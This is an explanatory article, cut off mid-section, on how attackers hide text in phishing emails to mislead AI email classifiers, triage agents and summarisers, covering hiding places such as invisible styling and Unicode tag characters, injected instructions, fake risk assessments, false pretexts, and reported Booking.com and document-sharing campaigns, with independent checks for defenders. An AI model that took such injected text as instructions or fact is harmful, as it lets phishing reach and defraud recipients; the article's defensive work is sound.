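# How injected text can mislead AI email security verdicts, and which signals to check independently

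## How an AI system judges an email

Phishing messages impersonate a trusted person or organisation to obtain passwords, money or data. Most organisations run software that examines each incoming email and decides whether to deliver it. For a long time, this software combined lists of known bad senders with statistical models of past spam. More recently, vendors have added large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate a response to a prompt, such as a label or a summary. An AI email classifier is any system that uses machine learning, often an LLM, to decide whether an email is malicious. Its decision, such as safe, suspicious or phishing, is called the verdict.

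The sender of a phishing email writes the text that the classifier reads, so an attacker can add passages meant for the classifier rather than the recipient. This injected text may change a phishing verdict to a safe one, or lead to a summary that leaves out the suspicious parts.

Estimates of how many organisations depend on AI for email security are rough. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, has the best recent figures from outside the email security trade. In the Forum's survey, 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, and phishing detection (52%) was a more common use than intrusion response or the analysis of user behaviour. A survey by the email security vendor Mimecast, which IT Brew reported in 2026, put the share using AI for threat detection and monitoring at 55%, up from 46% a year earlier.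 Both surveys count AI in general, so an older statistical spam filter would qualify.

The evidence that email security products use LLMs in particular comes from vendors' statements about their own products. Cisco (2024) wrote that modern email security products make heavy use of AI, including LLMs. In November of that year, Chitrakar (2024) announced in *Microsoft Ignite* that LLM-based content analysis had reached all customers of Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security product. Chitrakar also claims 99.995% accuracy in detecting attackers' intent, but this claim is less solid than the rollout because the post does not describe the test behind it.

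### The Harbour Tools invoice

In this invented example, a company's accounts department receives an email that looks like an invoice from Harbour Tools, a supplier whose real domain is harbourtools.example. The sender's address ends in harbourtools-billing.example. The link displays the supplier's real domain but opens pay-review.example. The attachment, Invoice_4471.pdf.html, looks like a PDF at a glance but is a web page. The message's code also contains a passage, hidden from the recipient, that describes the email as routine.

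The hyphen in the sender's address matters because it makes harbourtools-billing.example a different registrable domain from the supplier's. A registrable domain is the part of an address that someone registers, such as example.com in mail.example.com. Only the supplier could create billing.harbourtools.example, because that name lies inside its own domain, but anyone could register the hyphenated name, and here the attacker did. It is a lookalike domain, one registered because it resembles a known organisation's domain.

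Since the attacker owns the sending domain, the message also passes email authentication, a set of checks on whether a server may send mail for a domain. The checks work as intended, because the server does have permission to send for harbourtools-billing.example. They don't test whether that domain has any connection to Harbour Tools.

Four signals could give this email away:

| Signal | What the recipient sees | What the message contains |
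| --- | --- | --- |
| Link | harbourtools.example | A link to pay-review.example |
| Attachment | Something that looks like a PDF invoice | An HTML file, which opens in a browser |
| Sender domain | An address with "harbourtools" in it | harbourtools-billing.example, which the attacker registered |
| Impersonation | An invoice from a known supplier | No connection with that supplier |

### From receipt to verdict

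The receiving server gets the raw message, which is the email as transmitted, and software splits it into parts. The headers record the sender, the subject and the servers that handled the message. The body usually comes in two versions, one in HTML (the language of web pages) and one in plain text, and the two don't have to match. The software also separates out links and attachments for inspection. The recipient sees only the rendered message, which is what the mail program displays.

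How the software splits the message limits what a model can detect. If the software converts the HTML body to plain text first, the model may receive the link text harbourtools.example but not the address it links to. The hidden passage may well survive the conversion because it is ordinary text in the HTML.

Microsoft divides the filtering in Defender for Office 365 into four phases, and the invoice can serve to follow them.

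1. Edge protection blocks servers and domains with a known bad reputation. A freshly registered domain has no reputation, so the invoice probably gets through.
2. Sender intelligence covers authentication and signs of impersonation. The invoice passes authentication. A further check compares the sender with the people the recipient normally writes to, which should help if the accounts department has corresponded with the real Harbour Tools and help much less if it has not.
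3. Content filtering deals with the body, links and attachments. Machine-learning models look for phishing in the headers, body and web addresses. An antivirus engine identifies the true type of each file whatever its name, so that Invoice_4471.pdf.html counts as HTML. A sandbox, an isolated computer on which suspicious items can do no harm, opens the attachment and records what happens.
4. Post-delivery protection checks links again when someone clicks them, and can remove a message from the mailbox if later evidence turns against it.

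In the third phase, according to Microsoft, the sandbox opens every attachment, but it opens the web addresses in a message only when an earlier step has found the message or the address suspicious. If an earlier step mistakes the invoice for routine mail, pay-review.example could go uninspected at delivery. Microsoft does not specify whether an LLM's reading of the message influences the decision to open an address. A defender who runs a similar pipeline should find out whether it does in theirs, because if the link check depends on the model's verdict, an email that misleads the model can also avoid the link check.

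The system combines the results of its checks and models into a risk score, an estimate of how likely the message is to be malicious. It compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict, and each verdict has an action attached. On Microsoft's published spam scale, for example, a message with a spam confidence level of 5 or 6 counts as spam, and one with 7, 8 or 9 counts as high-confidence spam. By default, both go to the junk folder. Phishing goes to quarantine by default, where an administrator can review it. High-confidence phishing always goes to quarantine, and recipients cannot release it themselves.

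Thresholds make the attacker's job easier because injected text only has to lower an email's score below the cutoff. Suppose a filter quarantines everything that scores 0.70 or above, and the Harbour Tools invoice scores 0.78. Injected text that lowers the score to 0.66 is enough to get the invoice delivered. The system still rates it as more likely malicious than not, but the recipient sees it in the inbox without the score.

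### Three uses of a language model

An LLM may read the invoice at three separate points, and an error has different consequences at each.

Chitrakar announced the use of an LLM to filter email before delivery. The model analyses the intent of the text and assigns the email to a class of threat, such as payroll fraud or an invoice scam. Microsoft describes LLMs working with smaller language models and other machine-learning models, alongside separate detections for spoofed senders, impersonation and link reputation. If the LLM misjudges the invoice, these other components may still catch it, depending on their weight in the final score, which Microsoft does not publish.

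The next tool sorts reported emails for analysts. Suppose the invoice gets through and a clerk in accounts reports it. In Microsoft's product, the report starts the Phishing Triage Agent (since renamed the Security Alert Triage Agent). Microsoft explains that an LLM assesses the email using other tools, which can open links and files in a sandbox, examine screenshots and consult databases of known threats. If the agent classifies the threat as real, the incident stays open for an analyst. If it classifies the report as a false alarm, it closes the alert on its own.

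There is a strong case for automating the triage of reported emails because, according to Microsoft, more than 90% of them turn out to be harmless in most organisations. But the high share of harmless reports also makes mistakes hard to find afterwards. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 reported emails are real threats, and that injected text gets 4 of those dismissed. The 4 are then closed along with the 920 harmless ones, and an analyst who rechecks 50 of these 924 closed alerts at random has about a one in five chance of finding any of the 4. A misled triage tool also cancels a warning that a person had already given, which arguably makes this error worse than the same error in the filter.

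The third use is an assistant that summarises the inbox. It writes a few sentences with no score or threshold behind them, and the reader may never open the email. *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), an O365Reports post for administrators, includes among the risks a summary that presents a phishing email as legitimate and one that omits critical warnings. A summary of the Harbour Tools invoice could accurately state that a supplier has sent an invoice and asks for payment, but still omit all four signals.

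*Announcing Public Preview* (Da Gama Henriquez and Shaikh, 2026) introduced AI email summaries for security analysts who investigate attacks. The second and third uses are now less distinct, because an analyst may start from the same kind of text as the clerk.

### Why a model can take content for instructions

Developers train LLMs to follow instructions in ordinary language, so one model can classify, summarise and translate without separate programming for each task. Microsoft describes the usual arrangement, in which the system appends outside text, such as an email, to the user's request and gives the model the combined text. The model processes all of it as one sequence. Labels and markers can indicate where the email begins, but they are also text. The model learns during training to treat them as boundaries, but it sometimes fails to do so.

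*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLMs as email classifiers. Its main prompt assigns the model the role of a security analyst and lists five things to look for, including suspicious links and sender domains. The text of the email comes next, followed by a request to label it phishing or safe, so anything an attacker writes in the email sits between two parts of the defender's instructions.

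On 2,000 ordinary emails, half of them phishing, GPT-4o labelled 95% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The even split also makes any classifier look better than it would on real mail, where phishing is much rarer and false alarms weigh more heavily. Hasan and colleagues ran a second test with 20 phishing emails among 200, but some of the detection rates they report do not fit that number (97.5% of 20 would be 19.5 emails), so its results are hard to rely on. The models were given only the text of the emails, with no outside check of who had sent them.

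Prompt injection means influencing an LLM through text that it should not obey. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the user is someone else with an innocent request, and the attacker influences the model through content it is given to process. Email attacks are indirect. When a clerk asks for a summary of a message, or a filter uses the model to label it, the model also reads the attacker's text in that message. Microsoft points out that the attack needs no special file format and can use a plain text file.

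Microsoft's definition is narrower: it requires that the model misread the injected text as instructions. The hidden passage in the Harbour Tools invoice contains no instruction, only a claim that the email is routine, which a model could accept as fact without obeying anything. The verdict is wrong either way, so the distinction matters little to someone defending a classifier, except in detection, where a tool that searches for commands may miss a false statement.

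Microsoft now treats injection in email as a separate category of threat. In July, Microsoft (2026) began a public preview of a feature that detects such messages, classifies them as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. Microsoft (2026) later moved the general release from early September to early October. The announcement focuses on protecting AI assistants and agents from attackers who want to steal information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A passage that only describes an invoice as legitimate fits none of these aims well. According to O365Reports, the detector also relies partly on an LLM, so it too must read the attacker's text to judge it.

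### Who writes the evidence

Email is an unusually good channel for this sort of attack. Anyone can send a message to a published address, and the system will process it without the recipient doing anything. Above all, the attacker supplies most of what the classifier judges. In the invoice, this includes the display name, the subject, both versions of the body, the link's visible text and destination, and the attachment and its name. The attacker also indirectly supplies the authentication result by publishing the records that produce the pass.

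A few facts come from sources other than the attacker. The receiving server records which machine connected to it, a registry records when harbourtools-billing.example was registered, and the company's own accounts show which address Harbour Tools has used for past invoices. The link to pay-review.example and the HTML attachment do come from the attacker, but software can identify both without using a language model to interpret the message.

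An independent check tests a link, attachment or sender without relying on a language model's reading of the message text. A simple example is comparing harbourtools-billing.example with the supplier's domain on file. The two do not match, regardless of what the hidden passage says.

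## Text that the model reads and the recipient does not see

The hidden passage in the Harbour Tools invoice can work because the clerk reads the rendered message, while the classifier usually reads text extracted from the raw message. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) call this gap perceptual asymmetry, meaning that a language model still processes content a person is unlikely to notice.

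Koide and colleagues studied phishing websites and identified six hiding places: page metadata, comments and scripts, invisible text, visible text that people tend to overlook, images and other embedded media, and the web address. Most of these also exist in email, because an HTML email has much the same structure as a web page. Mail programs generally block scripts in the body of an email, but an HTML attachment can contain them. Text can also be hidden in the plain-text version of an email's body, which has no equivalent on a web page.

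Perceptual asymmetry covers both text that recipients can't see, such as a comment in the HTML, and text that they could see but probably won't notice, such as pale grey text in a footer. The claim about the second kind is weaker, because Koide and colleagues did not test whether people notice it.

### Hiding places and their traces

Parsers, the programs that split up messages and extract the text, differ in what they pass to the model, so a defender has to check their own parser's output.

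| Hiding place | What the recipient sees | What the parser passes to the model | Trace in the raw message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible styling | Nothing | The text, unless the parser takes styling into account | Text with no size, full transparency or a container too small to display it |
| Faint or tiny text | Something easy to overlook | The text, with no sign that it was faint | Type of a few pixels, or a colour close to the background |
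| Comments and metadata | Nothing in the message itself | The text if the model receives raw HTML; often nothing after conversion to plain text | Full sentences where technical notes normally go |
| A different plain-text version | Usually only the HTML version | One version or both | Two versions with different requests or links |
| Non-displaying Unicode characters | Nothing, or a word that looks normal | The characters, unless software removes them | Tag characters or unusual zero-width characters |
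| Text far below the message | Blank space, unless they scroll | All of it, up to any length limit | A long gap followed by unrelated text |
| Text in images | A picture, perhaps with small or pale writing | Nothing, unless the model receives the image or software extracts its text | Writing that appears when someone enlarges the image or raises the contrast |
| Words in a web address | Usually only the link's visible text | The full address or only the visible text | Claims or instructions around the registrable domain |

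The best evidence from real emails concerns text hidden with styling. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, monitored hidden text in emails from March 2024 to July 2025. Its *Too salty to handle* includes a scam email that impersonated PayPal and contained a cheerful sentence about an order in type one pixel high. In another case, the sender defined a style that hides text at the top of the document and applied it by name further down. A search for suspicious styling right beside the text would miss this, so a reliable check has to work out how each piece of text would look when the email is displayed.

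Metadata is more relevant to attachments and linked pages than to the body of an email. If a triage agent reads the source of Invoice_4471.pdf.html, it gets the page's full title, while the clerk who opens the file sees only the first few words in a browser tab. Koide and colleagues show how blank characters can push the rest of a title out of view.

When an email has both a plain-text and an HTML version, mail programs normally display the HTML. A parser may read the plain text instead because it needs no conversion. An attacker could then put a harmless delivery notice in the plain text and the fake invoice in the HTML, and the model would judge a message that the clerk never sees. Cisco Talos found hidden text in the preview line, header, body and attachments but does not discuss mismatched versions, so it is unclear how often attackers use them. The two versions are easy to compare, but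 many legitimate newsletters have a plain-text version that only tells the reader to open a web page. A payment request or link domain that appears in only one version is therefore a better sign of trouble than a difference in wording.

Recipients often skip text in a footer or far below the message, even though it isn't hidden. Defenders can have trouble telling injected text there from long email threads and legal disclaimers, which also contain a lot of text that few recipients read. A useful check is whether the text at the bottom is related to the message above it.

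Words in a web address are harder to notice in an email than on a website, because the recipient usually sees the link's text instead. An attacker can put reassuring words in a subdomain, before the registrable domain, or in the rest of the address after it. For instance, the attacker could use these words to present the destination as a security training exercise. The added words do not change the registrable domain, so the Harbour Tools link still leads to pay-review.example. Readable phrases in an address are not suspicious in themselves, because news sites and shops routinely include article or product titles.

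Two other methods don't fit the table. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda lists Base64 data, comments, invisible styling and zero-width characters as the four methods it often finds in phishing emails. Base64 is a standard way to write any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Email routinely uses it for attachments, so the encoding alone isn't evidence of an attack, and a defender has to decode the data and inspect the result.

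The other method is a manipulated font. A font maps each character code to a shape on the screen, so an attacker who supplies the font can make one letter look like another. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this to show people one text while a model read another. They tested web pages and PDFs with models that are now old. Many mail programs ignore fonts supplied by the sender, so this attack is more likely in attachments. It leaves a mismatch between the text that software extracts from the file and the text in a picture of the page.

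### What a screenshot removes

If the gap comes from the model reading the raw message, one remedy is to give it a picture of the rendered message instead. Microsoft Defender for Office 365 can do something similar by taking a picture of a message, extracting the visible text with optical character recognition (OCR) and analysing the result. The picture leaves out comments, metadata, fully transparent text and invisible characters. It also leaves out the plain-text version if the software renders the HTML.

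However, a screenshot does capture faint text, tiny text and writing inside images. Koide and colleagues gave each model a 1280 by 1280 pixel screenshot together with the page's HTML and address. They found that the more capable vision models were better at reading subtle text, and that the weaker ones seemed to be protected by their inability to read it well. This is a trade-off for defenders, because the visual ability that helps a model recognise a copied logo also helps it read pale text that the recipient overlooks. Since the models also had the HTML, the experiment doesn't show how well a screenshot works by itself.

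A screenshot also removes evidence that the defender needs. A screenshot of the Harbour Tools invoice leaves out the hidden passage, but it shows only the link's visible text, harbourtools.example, and not its destination, pay-review.example. The system has to extract link destinations and attachments separately.

A screenshot that covers only the first screen leaves out text far below the message, along with anything important that the recipient would scroll down to read. Some emails also contain separate layouts for phones and computers, so text that is invisible in the defender's screenshot may be visible on the recipient's phone.

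### Unicode tag characters

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number. Some of its characters have no visible shape, including the tag characters, which occupy the range U+E0000 to U+E007F. These include invisible counterparts of English letters, digits and punctuation marks, so they can spell out a sentence that takes up no space on the screen. Software that copies the text normally copies the tag characters too.

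Tag characters were originally meant to label the language of a passage. The Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* now describes that use as deprecated, meaning that the standard still includes it but advises against it. Some flag emoji still use tag characters.

Most flag emoji consist of two special characters that represent a two-letter region code. The Unicode Consortium's *PRI #299 Background* explains that this works for Guernsey and Puerto Rico, which have their own codes, but not for England, Scotland and Wales. Their flags instead use a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell a regional code, such as "gbwls" for Wales, and a closing tag character. A device that supports the sequence for Wales draws a single Welsh flag.

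The first version of Microsoft's rule for finding hidden instructions in email matched every tag character, so it kept catching harmless messages that contained one of these three flags. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were still harmless. They came from email security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing or forwarding messages with tag characters. These matches were few enough that a sudden increase was easy to spot.

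An exception for flags should match only the exact known sequences. If it allowed any tag characters after a black flag, an attacker could hide a message there. A strict list will occasionally raise a false alarm, for example on the Texas flag, which is encoded the same way. According to Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence*, only WhatsApp supports that flag.

A model is less certain to understand a message in tag characters. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions with an instruction to give a different answer hidden in invisible characters. When the models had no hint about the hidden text and could not run code, they followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run code but had no hint, the rate was 0% to 11%. Some models approached or reached 100%, but only when they could run code and their prompt mentioned the hidden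 instruction. Claude Opus 4 reached 100% with tag characters even when the prompt did not explain how to decode them.

An attacker who sends an email normally can't change the classifier's prompt, so the low figures apply more closely to a mail filter. They are somewhat reassuring, but Graves tested only instructions, not false statements like the one in the Harbour Tools invoice. A triage agent that can run code is also more exposed than a simple filter.

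### Hiding a message or splitting a word

An older use of the same invisible characters is to split words. If a sender puts one in the middle of "funding", the recipient still reads "funding", but a filter looking for that word may find two unfamiliar fragments instead. Microsoft found this kind of splitting in a 2026 phishing campaign that used tag characters, but found no instructions for AI systems in the messages it sampled.

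An attacker can split a word with invisible characters so that a filter no longer recognizes it. Unlike a hidden message, this attack does not depend on a model interpreting the added text. It can still affect a language model, because models process text in short pieces and a split word may produce pieces that were rare in the model's training data. Software can prevent the attack by removing the invisible characters first, which restores the original word.

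The traces are usually different enough to tell apart. A hidden message needs a long run of tag characters, which decode to readable words. Splitting leaves single invisible characters scattered through visible words, often those a phishing filter would look for. Cisco Talos found zero-width characters between the letters of "Norton LifeLock" in a phishing email that impersonated the company.

Much of the hidden text that Cisco Talos collected was meaningless padding that appears to target conventional filters. In one phishing email, invisible French words led Microsoft's language detection to misidentify a message written in English. Such cases show that attackers regularly hide text in email, but not that they had a language model in mind, so a defender who counts every case as prompt injection will overestimate the threat.

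### Hidden text in legitimate mail

Ordinary businesses hide text in their emails too. A common example is the preview line, which appears after the subject in the inbox list but often not in the opened message. Emails with separate layouts for phones and computers hide whichever layout doesn't suit the screen. Marketing emails often contain invisible tracking images. Many also include picture descriptions, which screen readers read aloud to blind recipients.

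Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Graves warns against removing all zero-width characters, because some Indic scripts need them to display letters correctly and some emoji use them to join several symbols into one. Even hidden text intended for an AI system can be benign. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes that teachers put tag characters in an assignment so that they can detect answers copied from a chatbot. A teacher who emails such an assignment would trigger a rule against hidden instructions.

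Cisco Talos reports that hidden content is far more common in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate email. The comparison covers about a month of messages that customers had reclassified, probably because they disagreed with the product's verdict, so ordinary mail may look different. The count also includes hidden tracking images, which contain no text.

Even if hidden text were much more common in malicious emails than in legitimate ones, that would not justify blocking every email that contains it. If 20 of 1,000 emails are malicious, and hidden text appears in 60% of those and 30% of the rest, a filter that did this would block 12 malicious emails and 294 legitimate ones.

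The content of the hidden text is more informative than its presence. A normal preview line continues the subject or summarises the offer. Cisco Talos found a preview line about soup recipes in a phishing email impersonating the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield. The passage in the Harbour Tools invoice is even stranger, because a real supplier has no reason to assure its customer that an invoice is routine in text the customer can't see.

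## False statements that lead a model to call an email safe

The hidden passage in the Harbour Tools invoice describes the email as routine. An attacker who wants a safe verdict could also use an instruction, a ready-made assessment or a false context. A defence that catches one of these can easily miss another.

An instruction is a command to give a particular answer, such as labelling the email safe. A ready-made assessment imitates the classifier's own output, for example a short analysis ending in a low risk rating, which the attacker hopes the model will repeat. A false context is a claim about the sender or the transaction that makes suspicious facts seem ordinary. If the attacker writes in the invoice that Harbour Tools now bills through an outside company, that would explain the unfamiliar domain, and the model may conclude that the email is safe without being told to.

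### Instructions and ready-made assessments

An injected instruction works only if the model follows it over the defender's prompt. Many defences target such instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), for instance, deals with attacks such as a command in a CV to recommend the candidate. A filter for these attacks can look for sentences addressed to software, which are rare in ordinary business mail.

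In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott (2026) report what their employer, the email security company Sublime Security, finds in real emails. They put the blunt commands familiar from headlines at less than 1%, and suspect that attackers changed tactics because developers now plan for such commands. The figure comes from one vendor, and the post doesn't give the number of emails behind it.

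Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" only for hidden text that changes a verdict, and "direct" for text that makes an AI agent take an action, such as forwarding mail. Both are indirect by the usual definition, so these terms can confuse a reader who compares reports.

An email that includes a ready-made assessment of itself can mislead the model without giving it a command. The classifier is prompted for an analysis and a label, and the email already contains both. The model might copy them or take them for the result of an earlier check. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model can mistake an attacker's data for other components of its input, not only for instructions. By that logic, it could mistake an assessment in an email for a scanner's report, especially if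 the system adds scanner results to the prompt as text.

Legitimate emails can also contain claims that they are safe. Some antivirus programs add a "virus-free" footer to outgoing messages, so a rule against every such claim would flag harmless email. An email that contains an analysis of itself with a risk rating is much stranger, because an honest sender has no reason to write one.

### Why a false context needs no instruction

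A classifier has to take context into account. If it ignored explanations such as a real supplier's note that its billing company has changed, it would flag many honest invoices. An attacker can exploit this by writing a false explanation, without changing the model's task.

The prompt that Hasan and colleagues tested asks the model to look for suspicious links and sender domains. A model that follows it notices harbourtools-billing.example, reads that Harbour Tools uses an outside billing company, and concludes that the domain makes sense. The model has followed the defender's prompt, but its conclusion rests on a false premise. Bertiger and Wescott, writing about hidden text that imitates harmless mail, describe the resulting decision as "incorrect, but well within the bounds of its design". That description fits a decision based on false context at least as well.

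Koide and colleagues call the equivalent technique on phishing websites "legitimate pretexting". The attacker presents the site as part of a training course, a research project or software development. They distinguish this from "role hijacking", which gives the model a different persona or a weaker standard of judgement. Legitimate pretexting was the most effective of the five main techniques in their main experiment, and models accepted such explanations despite clear signs of phishing.

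The training pretext is powerful because it explains everything suspicious in the email. A phishing exercise would normally include a copied logo and a fake login form, so further evidence of phishing is also consistent with the pretext. A claim about a billing company explains less but is more believable in an invoice.

### Why a false context is harder to recognise

The wording gives a defender little to search for, because an honest supplier and an attacker could send exactly the same sentence about a new billing company. A model that sees only the message can't tell which one is honest. A more capable model might detect a clumsy or inconsistent story, but it still can't determine from the text whether the billing change is real.

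Koide and colleagues tried two defenses against this. Their prompt warns the model about pretexts such as education and research, which helps only if the attacker uses that sort of pretext. They also give the model information that the attacker did not write, a list of domains known to belong to the brand, because attackers can make "plausible but unverifiable claims".

An attacker can also put false context in the visible body of an email, where a sentence about a billing company can mislead both the clerk and the model. Attackers have a reason to hide a command to an AI system, because a clerk who saw one in an invoice would probably be alarmed. Software that removes hidden text would leave the visible sentence about the billing company in place, and a screenshot of the message would include it.

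A sender's explanation for using a new domain may be evidence against them. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices from unfamiliar domains, and 100 of them are fraudulent. If 30% of the genuine invoices and 60% of the fraudulent ones explain the new domain, then 270 genuine and 60 fraudulent invoices contain an explanation. Fraud makes up about 18% of these, compared with 10% of the whole group. A model that lowers the risk score because of the explanation would be changing it in the wrong direction.

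These percentages are invented, and the real ones will vary between companies. But an attacker can easily add an explanation whenever it might help, so the explanation should not lower the risk score until something outside the message confirms it.

### Four explanations for the Harbour Tools invoice

Each of the four signals in the Harbour Tools invoice has an innocent explanation that an attacker could supply:

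| Signal | Suspicious fact | False context | Outside fact that would confirm or refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link | The text shows harbourtools.example, but the link opens pay-review.example | A tracking service records the click and then opens the supplier's site | The link's final destination, and whether Harbour Tools uses that service |
| Attachment | Invoice_4471.pdf.html is a web page | The supplier now sends invoices in a secure document format that opens in a browser | The format of past invoices, and the supplier's answer if the format has changed |
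| Sender domain | harbourtools-billing.example is not the supplier's domain | An outside billing provider sends the supplier's invoices | The supplier's record in the accounts system, or a call to the phone number already on file |
| Impersonation | An unfamiliar sender uses a known supplier's name | The message continues an earlier conversation | The company's own mail logs |

In the first three explanations, the attacker admits the suspicious fact. Confirming with software that the attachment is an HTML file therefore doesn't disprove the claim about a browser-based format. The defender has to check the explanation as well as the fact.

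Legitimate email often uses tracking services, so a mismatch between a link's text and its address doesn't prove phishing. A real tracking link to the supplier's site should end at harbourtools.example. If the link ends at a login page on pay-review.example, the tracking explanation is false, or at least incomplete, and Harbour Tools would have to confirm that the page belongs to a service it uses. Following a link safely takes some care because it may pass through several addresses.

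A file name can make a false claim about the document's format. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing email whose attachment had "PDF" and a number of pages in its name. The file was an SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. Past invoices can show which file types a supplier normally sends. If every earlier invoice from Harbour Tools was a PDF and an HTML file arrives, the accounts department should confirm the change with the supplier.

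The claim that an invoice comes from an outside billing provider is probably the hardest to dismiss, since many companies do outsource their billing and the invoice passes email authentication. The accounts department needs to check the claim using contact details it had before the invoice arrived. Calling a phone number in the invoice can't confirm the claim, because the attacker may answer.

Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to vendor details. This only helps if the approver checks information outside the email, because a person can be misled by the same explanation as the model.

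The earlier conversation is easy to fake because the quoted messages below a reply are ordinary text in which the sender can write anything. Eaton (2026), in *Fake W-9 leaves evidence of multiple financial fraud attacks*, describes a fraud that used an entirely fabricated thread. Its first message appeared to come from a senior executive at the software company ServiceNow and gave advance notice of an invoice. A reader who started with that message would expect the invoice before reaching it.

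The company's mail logs can show whether anyone there has exchanged messages with harbourtools-billing.example. A missing record is a reason to ask the supplier but doesn't prove fraud, because the conversation might have happened by phone or the company might have deleted the older logs. If an attacker has taken over a real supplier's email account, the logs will show genuine earlier contact even though the new message is fraudulent.

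One false claim can also explain several signals. If the model accepts that Harbour Tools now uses an outside billing provider, it could attribute the separate domain, the link to a separate payment page and the unusual format of the attached invoice to that one change instead of treating them as separate warnings. This makes the claim more persuasive, but a single call to Harbour Tools can refute it and leave the domain, the link and the attachment unexplained again.

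### The false Booking.com invoice

On September 6, 2025, an attacker sent an email disguised as a Booking.com invoice. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports an analysis of the email by the security company StrongestLayer. The email's HTML contained a large block of text hidden from the recipient, part of which instructed a language model to classify the email as benign.

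The block also contained a ready-made assessment that described the email as a normal invoice notice from a business partner and rated the risk as low. It mentioned the HTML attachment as something for the recipient to review. A model that repeated this assessment would describe the attachment correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion. The supposed business relationship is a small piece of false context, so this email combined all three approaches.

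StrongestLayer found that the attachment exploited Follina, a Windows vulnerability that lets an attacker run code through a Microsoft diagnostic tool. Microsoft released a patch in 2022, but Muhammad Rizwan, StrongestLayer's chief technology officer, estimated that tens of millions of Windows installations might still be vulnerable. If the exploit worked, the malicious code downloaded and ran a second file, which also contained injected text. The attacker apparently expected AI tools to examine the malware as well as the email.

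StrongestLayer directly observed the hidden text, the exploit and the second file. It inferred the attacker's intent, but the inference is strong because the hidden text addresses a language model and specifies the verdict. The block also included irrelevant comments in several languages. Their purpose is less certain, but SC Media says they were probably meant to confuse scanners that detect a message's language.

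The evidence doesn't show that the injected text worked. SC Media writes that the attack used prompt injection to bypass AI scanners, but it doesn't name a scanner that let the email through or report a test. Rizwan argues more generally that AI security tools are open to the same attacks as general chatbots because the underlying technology is similar enough, even though the security tools often have additional training on threat data and clean their input more thoroughly. That is a good reason to test a filter against such an email, but a defender can't infer from it how the filter would perform.

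StrongestLayer's advice included showing full file extensions, so that recipients can see when an apparent document is really an HTML file. With that setting on, a recipient would see the .html at the end of Invoice_4471.pdf.html, regardless of the model's verdict.

### The document-sharing email with invented browser data

Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a more puzzling campaign that Sublime Security reported in June 2026. Their example is a fake document-sharing email, which claimed that a file from the recipient's own organisation was waiting for review and would soon expire.

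The review button opened a Google Meet address that redirected through another domain and a fake challenge page, which imitated the checks websites use to block automated visitors. The chain ended at a page designed to steal passwords. One domain along the way had "nasa-gov" in front of its registrable domain, although it had nothing to do with NASA.

A long blank space followed the button, then a passage in small grey type, then an unrelated email thread that had started as a customer support ticket. The grey passage was presented as data from Microsoft's Edge browser about the user's open tabs. It listed one invented tab and marked it as the page the user was viewing. The text then changed to the first person, as if an AI assistant were explaining how it used the data, and ended with an incomplete sentence about ignoring embedded instructions.

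The passage is a false context that misstates the origin of the text, rather than facts about a supplier or an invoice. It contains no request for a safe verdict and no risk rating. A model that accepted the claim would mistake part of an attacker's email for information from the user's browser. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* warns about this confusion between components.

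Scholten and Filar infer that the attacker wanted an AI security scanner to overlook the phishing message. They think the attacker used the first person so that the model would adopt the text as its own reasoning, and intended the last sentence to become a rule the model would apply to itself. They suggest that the supposedly active tab could draw the model's attention to the injected content. They are less sure why the attacker included the browser data as a whole, which they think could also have been meant to identify the phishing kit or pass information to the phishing page.

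These inferences are somewhat uncertain. An email filter has no obvious reason to receive a list of browser tabs, so the passage seems better suited to an assistant inside a browser. It also begins with a stray remark about old HTML editors and stops in the middle of a sentence. The attacker may have copied some of the text from an AI tool by accident, a possibility Scholten and Filar do not discuss.

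A defender can reject the false context without determining intent. A classifier's developer knows what information the software adds to the model's prompt. If the software never adds browser data, any browser data in the prompt must have come from the email.

Sublime's detection system and its AI agent for analysing suspicious messages both flagged the emails. Several of the signals they used did not depend on the grey passage. The review button did not lead to a known document-sharing service, and the Google address redirected to a malicious domain. The sender's domain had never communicated with the target company, and Sublime found no link between the two organisations. The unrelated thread was also suspicious, though recognising this requires reading some of the text.

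This shows that the attack failed against Sublime's product, but not that it fooled any other product. The evidence is also selective, because a vendor mostly learns about attacks that it catches or that someone reports.

Even if the Booking.com email did reach an inbox, the filter might have missed it for reasons unrelated to the injected text, such as a sender with a good reputation. To isolate the text's effect, someone would have to run the same email through the same filter with and without the injected text. Neither SC Media nor Scholten and Filar report such a comparison.

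## Added text that dilutes the evidence or stops the analysis

An attacker can also lower a risk score with text that makes no claim about the email. If the hidden passage in the Harbour Tools invoice were a few paragraphs from a real newsletter, it would make the message as a whole look more like ordinary mail without explaining the unfamiliar domain or telling the model what to answer. Other text can keep the model from finishing its analysis, which leaves the system without a verdict.

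### Good words in statistical spam filters

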